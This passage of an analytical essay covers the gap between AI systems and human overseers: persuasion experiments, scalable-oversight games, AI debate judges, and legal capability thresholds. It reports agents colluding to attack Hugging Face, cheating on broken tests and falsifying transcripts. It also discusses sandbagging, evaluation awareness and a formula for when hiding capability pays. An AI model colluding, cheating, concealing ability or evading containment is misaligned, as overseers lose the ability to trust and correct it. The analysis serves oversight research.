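### Persuasion against expert humans

Influence is one area where researchers have directly measured the gap between people and AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to compete against AI at changing minds, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted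 with an AI about something unrelated, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. A separate experiment used professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

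| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found no individual persuader who was reliably better than the AI.

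The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters took 95 seconds and wrote about 54. The limits also reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number closely predicted persuasive effect across both human and AI persuaders. A lawmaker could impose similar limits on a lender's negotiating system, but the slowed system would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion, and the borrower is more like one of the ordinary people.

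The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised an average of 6.6 pence more and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. This has some bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, but it does not refute it, because giving a few pence to charity hardly harms the giver.

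Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A borrower who signs a contract has less time to recover, because the contract binds her even if she later changes her mind. On the other hand, the participants had agreed to be in a study and were talking with strangers, and the researchers did not test experienced salespeople or negotiators.

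Persuasion is also only part of bargaining. To measure the rest, researchers could randomly assign borrowers weaker or stronger AI agents and have the agents negotiate identical loans with the same lender. If people with the weaker agent paid 11.5 percent interest and those with the stronger one paid 10.5 percent, the weaker agent would cost about $100 in the first year on a $10,000 loan. The researchers should then ask both groups how satisfied they were with their agent. If both were equally satisfied, the people with the weaker agent would have lost money without noticing, so they could not be expected to buy a better agent.

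### What AI systems know about people

An information gap needs a separate measure, because AI can be persuasive without knowing much about someone. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuaders did not know the participants, and AI's lead came mainly from the amount of information it could put into a conversation. A system that also had a person's bank records might do better, but testing that would require comparing versions with and without them.

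A system gets information about someone either from records it can access or by inferring facts from what the person says. Access is easier to measure, because an auditor can list which files a lender's system reads and which of its instructions the applicant can see. To measure inference, researchers could take people's messages, hide facts they already know about the writers, and ask both an AI system and human readers to guess them. Raw accuracy would be misleading. If 30 percent of applicants had missed a rent payment, a system that always guessed "no" would be right 70 percent of the time without inferring anything from the messages.

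An AI system's skill at reading people does not necessarily improve with its other abilities. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solved extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what users wanted. He was summarising mostly negative feedback from users, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

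Researchers can also estimate how much a gap in knowledge is worth. Suppose they tell half of a group of borrowers that the lender will accept as little as 9 percent. Those borrowers settle at 10 percent on average, while the rest settle at 12. Hiding the minimum is then worth about $200 a year to the lender on a $10,000 loan. By this measure, a single hidden number might matter much more than a large body of technical secrets that barely affects the outcome.

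The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues revealed another information gap. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and people felt just as well informed after hearing inaccurate claims. Human persuaders benefited from this too, but AI makes several times as many claims per conversation, so a listener would have several times as many to check.

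### What people know about AI systems

People learn about an AI system mainly by testing it, and a test is informative only if the system behaves similarly in real use. A model might recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can measure this by mixing transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use and asking the model to sort them. If half are tests, accuracy above the 50 percent expected from guessing would indicate some awareness of being tested. Researchers must then check separately whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Even perfect recognition doesn't distort the results if the model's behaviour stays the same, but if a model recognises only a tenth of tests and changes its behaviour in those, the results could still miss a rare but dangerous habit.

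A model can distort a test by deliberately performing below its ability, which is called sandbagging, or by cheating to score above it. A legal threshold might encourage sandbagging. Mowshowitz's worries about GPT-6.2 Astra include sandbagging and a tendency to produce whatever an AI grader will score highly. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol by using software to search the records of each run for suspicious behaviour and having people review what it found. Its count is a minimum, because any cheating it missed was recorded as a success.

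Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can learn from reading this chain of thought, but only if the model needs to write down the important steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how much that model can do without written reasoning, using 37 benchmarks that leave no room for it. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had reached that level on four. The benchmarks contain too few tasks that GPT-6 Astra cannot do, so the paper offers only a rough estimate of the model's time horizon.

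Overseers therefore cannot count on seeing the reasoning behind every decision. A model may need so few steps to conclude that an applicant sounds desperate and should not hear about the cheaper repayment plan that it does not have to write them down. The experiment shows that GPT-6 Astra can solve many problems without writing anything down, but not that it hides any such reasoning. Longer plans would be harder to work out without written steps.

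Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. Interpretability research tries to translate those numbers into something people understand. A common method is to collect examples in which the model is known to be lying or telling the truth, and train a small program to use the internal numbers to distinguish the two. The program may fail on a kind of lie missing from the examples. Developers can therefore have complete access to a model and still not know what it will do. In Rost's terms, they don't yet know how much of the model is merely opaque and how much is incomprehensible.

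### What developers can do that a model cannot

Despite these problems, people have a large advantage in being able to test an AI system before they use it. The lender in the loan example could run its system on thousands of invented applicants, change only an applicant's age or postcode, and see whether the offer changed. It could not test a loan officer this way. If the system misled one applicant in every thousand, testers would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once in 3,000 conversations, provided that it treated invented applicants the same as real ones and the testers could recognise a misleading answer.

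Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave logs, written reasoning and records of their internal computations, so their work is easier to audit than the same work done by people. Companies can also monitor AI agents constantly, which human staff would not accept. A developer can copy a model, retrain it and compare the versions. The information gap therefore favours people in some respects, since the model cannot do any of this to the developer.

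Some outside investigators can see evidence that the public cannot. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company gave it unusual access. Anthropic then used its right to redact the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions removed most of the evidence its investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

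The redactions hid facts from the public that METR and Anthropic both knew. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about them. Publishing everything would have narrowed the gap between the public and the two organizations but left this uncertainty in place, which matches Akerlof's distinction between hidden knowledge and shared ignorance.

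### A profile of GPT-6.2 Astra

Test results for one current model show how much a single score would leave out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives several of the company's own test results. In one test, which used real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91 percent on a single attempt, so the model's apparent capability depends considerably on whether the score requires one correct answer or five.

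| Aspect | Evidence | How people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among models | One of the two models at the top of Epoch's index | Unknown, since the ranking contains no people |
| Real office work | Below Epoch's standard for its employees, according to Hong | Epoch's staff are ahead on the tasks tested |
| Questions about spreadsheets | Right on all five attempts for 62.5 percent of questions | Unknown without a human score |
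| Research ideas | OpenAI staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind the model | People are ahead, in the opinion of those people |
| Understanding requests | Often misreads what users want, according to Mowshowitz | A competent assistant would probably do better |
| Persuasion | Experiments on older models only | AI is probably ahead in short text conversations |
| Unwritten reasoning | Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks | Overseers may see no written trace of short reasoning |

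An average of these rows would be useless to a regulator. In the loan negotiation, strong persuasion and a poor grasp of the applicant's needs could cancel out in the average, even though together they are worse for her than either alone. Mohseni's κ has a similar problem, because neither a time horizon nor a benchmark score measures how much an AI achieves towards its own goal. The evidence supports claims such as "this system out-persuades trained debaters in text", but not the claim that AI is some number of times more capable than people.

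### Measurements that would settle more

Comparing three groups would do most to resolve the disagreement: people working alone, people working with widely available AI, and the strongest AI system working by itself. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons between people and AI for research tasks, and researchers could extend these to negotiating a loan or checking a medical bill. If people with ordinary AI tools did as well as the strongest system, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that the gap largely disappears when people have good tools. If they did much worse without realising it, the case for duties of loyalty would be stronger, because people cannot protect themselves from a loss they do not notice.

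Companies could pick a random sample of workplace tasks before anyone knows which ones AI will attempt. That would remove doubt about whether staff are delegating easier or harder jobs than before. They should time insiders as well as newcomers, which would show how much of Naam's gap comes from METR's choice of human testers.

Rost's threshold needs another kind of test, in which overseers judge work whose faults the experimenters already know. The experimenters would record both how often the overseers were right and how capable the system was, because a very capable system may produce work that is easy to check. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies track how often AI-made errors escape human review, and share sensitive figures confidentially with auditors or governments. Since developers hold most of the evidence, an outsider would need the authority to see the raw records and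 publish their findings.

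## Whether human control weakens as the gap grows

People may still be able to control a system that outperforms them by checking its work, limiting its access or using other AI systems to watch it. Researchers have begun to measure how well these methods work as the gap widens. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests several times, which gave investigators real cases to study.

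### Oversight as a rated contest

Scalable oversight is the general name for ways in which weaker overseers could supervise stronger AI systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled it as a game in which a system tries to get something past an overseer. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the difference between the two ratings predicts who will win. If *G* is the overseer's rating and *S* is the system's, the overseer's chance of success is

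*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, *p* is one half. An overseer 400 points behind has a chance of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, and one 800 points behind has a chance of about 1 percent.

Those ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues compared them with models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, to see how that skill depends on general capability. They assumed that a model cannot play at all below some level of general capability, that its skill rises in a straight line above that level, and that it eventually levels off because no better play is possible. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is much cleverer. If an oversight task levels off in this way, then once a system reaches that limit, widening its lead in general capability gives it no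 further advantage at that task.

A gap of 400 general points can therefore produce a larger or smaller gap in skill at the game. If every 100 general points add only 50 points of skill at the game for both players, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24 percent of the time. If the rules also give the overseer an advantage worth 200 points, the contest is even.

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games against each other, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general capability.

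| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more skill from general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

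The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas players who act at random almost never win the other three games. All four estimates indicate weak oversight, and the researchers found that success generally falls further as the gap grows.

The third column is more encouraging because in three of the games, overseers gain more from general capability than the systems they oversee. If both sides improved equally, keeping the gap at 400 points, the overseer's chances would rise in those three games and fall only in Backdoor Code. Even there, the stronger models did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked, and the flaws they planted were no harder to spot.

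### Oversight in stages

The estimates in the table allow for an extra technique, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Dividing oversight into stages helps only when the task already favours the overseer. Suppose the system is 400 general points ahead of the overseer, each general point adds one point of skill at the game, and the rules favour the overseer by 400 points. Direct oversight then succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the overseer first checks a model 200 points ahead, and that model checks the final system, each stage succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four stages, the overall success rate falls to 52 percent because there are more chances to fail. If the rules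 favour neither side, direct oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time and two-stage oversight 6 percent.

The risk of losing control accumulates with each new generation of AI. If each generation brings a 10 percent chance of permanently losing control, the chance that people still have control after seven generations is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The chance would fall to that level in seven years if a new generation came every year, and in three and a half years if one came every six months. Developers could therefore reduce the risk in a given decade by releasing new generations less often, even if they could not make each one safer.

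### What the games leave out

All the players in these games, including the overseers, were AI models. A person who is less capable than an AI system overall may still notice things that a weaker model misses. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to deceive, and a system that became deceptive through training might behave differently. In Wargames the models only acted out an escape in writing, and a model that can describe a plan may be unable to carry it out. The flaws in Backdoor Code were simpler than real ones and often obvious to human readers.

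The researchers played single stages and calculated the rest by multiplying the chances, which assumes that the stages fail independently. But checks can fail together, as Rost argues. Most of the games also leave out what people can do before a contest begins, such as testing copies of a system or denying it access to tools. The percentages are best read as evidence about the direction of change under particular rules, not as estimates of how likely people are to lose control of a real system.

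### Human and AI judges of the same debates

Researchers have since tried only one of these games, debate, on a large number of people. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported on 507 human participants and a range of AI judges, who all dealt with the same kind of material. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

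About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, which let the researchers see whether debate corrected or misled them. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
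| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved by 16 points, even though they were probably the furthest behind the debaters. If control simply declined with the gap, they should have benefited least. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, the small model became much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant. People facing the same model learned something from a debate but nothing from a single adviser, so the method of oversight also made a difference when the gap was the same.

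The human result still shows only weak control. People's final accuracy was only about eight percentage points above chance, and most of the AI judges that the researchers had not given false beliefs were much more accurate. Those models' training data probably included many of the facts, so debate added less new information. Carro and colleagues did not vary the capability gap directly, and people differ from AI judges in many other ways, so the study cannot show how accuracy changes as the gap widens. Its questions also depended on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, which might be much harder to judge.

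People were right more often when they were confident. In a pooled sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61 percent of judgements were right. Among judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75 percent were right, but these were only 28 percent of the total. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and investigate the rest, but it would need time to investigate nearly three quarters of its cases.

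Adding more AI judges helped less, and panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority were more likely to give up their answer if it was right than if it was wrong. The reverse was true on panels that mixed different models and personas, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent. A regulator that relied on AI judges would therefore have some reason to buy them from more than one company, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

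### AI systems as assistants to overseers

AI can also help by fixing faults in other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception, unsupported claims and excessive agreement with users. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model.

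The researchers scored a method by how much of the distance to perfect behaviour it closed. If a model behaved well 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, the method closed half the distance. They combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed all of the distance on one test and none on another scored zero. This stopped agents from succeeding by improving on only one test.

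The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so overseers could afford far more attempts than before.

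In most of these experiments, a strong system repaired much weaker ones, but overseers worry about the reverse case, in which the overseer is weaker than the system. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released model on the ten faults, the only ones the researchers measured. The approach also requires a reliable test for each fault. People who have to judge an AI researcher's work by eye can miss small flaws, and those are the cases in which they most need help.

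The agents needed supervision. Chen and colleagues excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent) after detecting cheating, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The monitor that checked the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots, and the true rate of cheating could be higher.

### The oversight gap

These studies suggest that a capability gap differs from a failure of oversight. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people achieve. They developed the idea for AI systems that do AI research, but it applies more widely. They also distinguish the oversight people achieve from their capacity, meaning what they could achieve with their skills, staff and tools. A company with plenty of capacity may still skip reviews to save time or money.

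More capable AI can widen or close the gap between the work that needs human review and the work people are able to review. Suppose a company's AI agents produce 100 pieces of work a week that need careful review, and staff review 80 of them, leaving a gap of 20. The company then installs faster agents that produce 300 such pieces a week, and better tools allow staff to review 240. Staff now review three times as much work, but the gap has also tripled, to 60. If the new agents are also more reliable, so that only 200 pieces need careful review, staff can review all of them.

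Chan and colleagues list several other ways automation could widen the gap. Companies may employ fewer people who could do the checking, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. If AI speeds up research, each decision may also lead to a larger jump in capability and so need more careful review. But people who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, though their employers might prefer them to build the next model.

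Human oversight can also fall short when the AI system is no more capable than the person checking it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that overseers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They argue that effective oversight depends on people's skills and motivation, the technology, and the organisation, which sets the time available and decides who is responsible. Suppose a lender requires a loan officer to approve every contract its AI system negotiates, but allows her 30 seconds for each and criticises her for delays. She might easily spot an unfair contract if she had ten minutes. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because they give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

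### A measure of human power

Instead of asking how well people supervise a system, one can ask how much they are still able to achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that designers could build into an AI system's objective. Leaving out a discount for delay, and with the setting they favour, a person's power in bits is

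power = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*ₙ²)

where each *C* is the person's chance of achieving one possible goal if she pursues it. Suppose the loan applicant could choose among four repayment plans and be certain of getting the one she picked. Every *C* is 1, so her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the system hides two of the plans, she has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it shows her all four but grants her choice only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. That is the same as having one plan and no choice. Because the formula squares each chance, two dependable options count for more than four unreliable ones.

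Heitzig and Potham then combine different people's power, giving extra weight to those with the least. In one version, if two people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for the first can make up for taking away the second's only bit. For a system with this objective, giving one borrower more options could not compensate for leaving another with none.

Heitzig and Potham give a simplified example in which a system with this objective would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also expect that such a system might gain more power for itself than it gave to people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. People's measured power could therefore rise even as the capability gap widened and they lost the ability to remove the system.

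The measure also takes the system's behaviour as given. If the lender's system reliably grants whichever plan the applicant chooses, she has 2 bits even if it could refuse her at any time. Pettit would say it dominates her. A regulator could use the measure to detect that people's options had shrunk, but would need another way to find out whether the system could take away the options they still had. So far, the proposal is a theory with simplified examples. Calculating the measure for a real society would require a good model of how people behave and what they might want.

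### Two incidents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents gave investigators evidence about human control outside a designed experiment. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through shared software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

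Many of the agents were working on tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

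The investigation also shows how much overseers may come to depend on AI. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and could not read them all, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing at the time of the incident. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents that produced them, and METR found that its automated search had missed some. The investigators could hardly have covered the material in six days without AI help, but they had to allow for mistakes in the AI's analysis.

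Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the activity had continued from 25 to 28 July. According to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Incident Report*, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The paper leaves uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

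### A capability gap or poor configuration

Some features of both incidents suggest that the capability gap contributed to them. Less capable agents could not have broken into a company's servers, and METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The overseers had not foreseen this kind of cooperation. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an investigator who worked on the METR report calls the episode a "major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. On this reading, overseers will keep being surprised because more capable agents will keep finding possibilities that their designers missed.

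Other features point to poor configuration and weak incentives. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but shared software that was not designed to keep users apart. Agents given impossible tasks could pass only by cheating. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI had chosen permissive conditions, with internet access on and misuse filters off. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes gaps in how people monitor and contain such agents. Overseers did not need to understand anything beyond human ability to avoid these faults. Better isolation and a test that rewarded agents for reporting broken tasks might have prevented much of the trouble, but a company in a hurry has a reason to skimp on both.

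The two readings are largely compatible. Shared software is harmless while agents are too weak to exploit it, so greater capability turns an ordinary engineering mistake into a security incident. People can respond by building better barriers, at least while they can still work out which ones a system might get round. The incidents don't show that overseers have reached the point Rost calls radical, because investigators could follow what the agents had done and why it was wrong. Much of the evidence came from the agents' own written reasoning.

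### Evidence that would separate the two readings

METR's investigation could not settle the question because its agreed scope excluded both how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that in July, shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, including the agents' motives and the training and deployment conditions that produced them.

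Experiments could vary capability and configuration separately. Suppose researchers ran a weaker and a stronger model through the same impossible tasks, 1,000 times each under weak isolation and again under strong isolation. If the stronger model left its permitted scope in 80 runs under weak isolation and 2 under strong isolation, better engineering would be nearly enough to contain it, but not if it still did so in 60 runs under strong isolation. Researchers could compare these results with the weaker model's to see how much of the problem was new to the stronger model. To measure the effect of incentives, they could then repeat the experiment with solvable tasks, and with a reward for admitting failure.

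They would also have to separate the effects of capability from those of training. Mythos 5 took most of the actions that AISI found, but that could be because it was more capable, because its training had made it more persistent, or because AISI ran it more often. Comparing models of similar ability with different training would help, as would publishing the number of runs for each model. All of these tests would be less informative if the models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

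Finally, researchers could give overseers records of agents' work containing violations the researchers had already identified. If trained overseers with enough time found nearly all of them, and overworked overseers did not, the answer would be more staff or fewer agents. If trained overseers with enough time and good tools still missed more violations as the agents became more capable, that would be direct evidence that the gap itself was weakening control. Outsiders could do some of this testing with published models, but not with the internal model most involved in the Hugging Face attack, which METR was unable to query.

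## Whether asymmetry can work as a legal test

A company needs to know whether a law applies to its AI system. It could not be sure under a rule covering any system "far more capable than the people it deals with", because nobody can measure that gap with a single number. Legislators worried about the gap need a legal test based on something officials can measure.

A legal test could be based on the computing power used to train a model, the model's results on capability tests, the developer's evidence that it can control the model, or how far AI in general still depends on people.

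| Trigger | Does it follow the gap? | Can officials check it before harm? | How could someone get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well each year | Yes, even before training starts | Use better algorithms, or spread training over many small sites |
| Tested capability | Yes, if the tests include people | Only once the model exists | Score low on purpose |
| Demonstrated control | Yes, for control asymmetry | Partly, since tests may differ from real use | Behave well only during tests |
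| Dependence on people | Yes for humanity as a whole, no for one user | Yes, but slowly | Keep staff whose work no longer matters |

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, gives two ways for a model to enter that category. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which officials judge with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for designation, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begin with the model's size, training data and training compute.

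The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Developers plan such runs in advance, so a regulator can know that a model will exceed the threshold before it exists. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

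The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ is becoming outdated, however. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), published in April, Bertuzzi described it as a product of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

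Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who favours freedom for AI systems) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in two years at the slow rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the fast rate. Some models also become more capable when they run for longer, without adding to their training compute.

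The threshold can therefore cover models that have become ordinary and miss efficient ones that are as capable as last year's leaders. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will cover fewer ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones.

### Models compared with models

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* contains the same comparison, which is with other models rather than with people. A model could outperform every human lawyer and fall outside the definition because other models were better, while the most advanced models would have met it even when people outperformed them at almost everything. Article 51 is a rule about leading models, so it tracks the gap between AI and people only as long as those models are also the ones that exceed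 people most.

The choice of reference model affects which models qualify. In a study for the Commission, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several benchmarks into one score and compare it with the score of a reference model. In their illustration, nine of 33 models score at least as high as the reference, OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the Commission chose OpenAI's later o1-preview instead, only two would qualify, even though the other seven would be no less capable than before. They recommend updating the threshold every six months and accept that some models will drop out.

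This is defensible because new models bring unfamiliar risks, while companies and police have had time to adapt to older ones. But if the worry is that a system can manipulate the people it talks to, those people are no safer when a more capable system appears elsewhere.

Lawmakers could write a human comparison into the rule, for example by covering any model that changes people's minds more than trained debaters do. Research on persuasion shows that experiments can make this comparison, but a regulator would have to recruit debaters again for each important model and decide whether the debaters could use AI.

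### What a capability test can miss

Testing a model directly avoids the guesswork in a compute threshold, but it can't begin until a developer has at least partly trained the model. Even then, the results may be incomplete. According to a recital in the AI Act, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market.

In the study for the Commission, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came third from the bottom of the 33 models because it kept running out of its allotted text before it could submit an answer. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing models in stages and clearing any that score below, say, 65 percent on the first benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9 percent, so it would have been cleared. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known faults. A real regulator would presumably notice this fault, but a developer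 who wanted a low score could deliberately introduce a less obvious one.

They recommend that the regulator prescribe exactly how to run each test, forbid training on the test questions, and use its own result if it gets a better one from the same model by the same method. They also think reputation will discourage cheating, because customers don't want a model with poor scores. That seems right for mathematics or coding, but less convincing for a test of hacking or manipulation, where a low score might even help sell the product.

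AI companies also set their own capability thresholds, usually by naming a dangerous ability and promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. The company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Under a legal threshold, someone outside the company would do at least one of those jobs.

### When hiding ability pays

An AI system might also lower its own score. Mohseni analyses this as a game in which people see the result of an evaluation and then either halt the AI or let it continue. A highly capable AI can show its ability or pay some cost to hide it. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, it gains by hiding whenever

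cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V

where η (eta) is the chance that the evaluation detects the concealment and V is the value to the AI of continuing. If continuing is worth 100, hiding costs 20 and detection works 30 percent of the time, an honest AI gets 0 because people halt it. One that hides gets 0.7 × 100 − 20, or 50. Detection would have to work more than 80 percent of the time to make hiding unprofitable.

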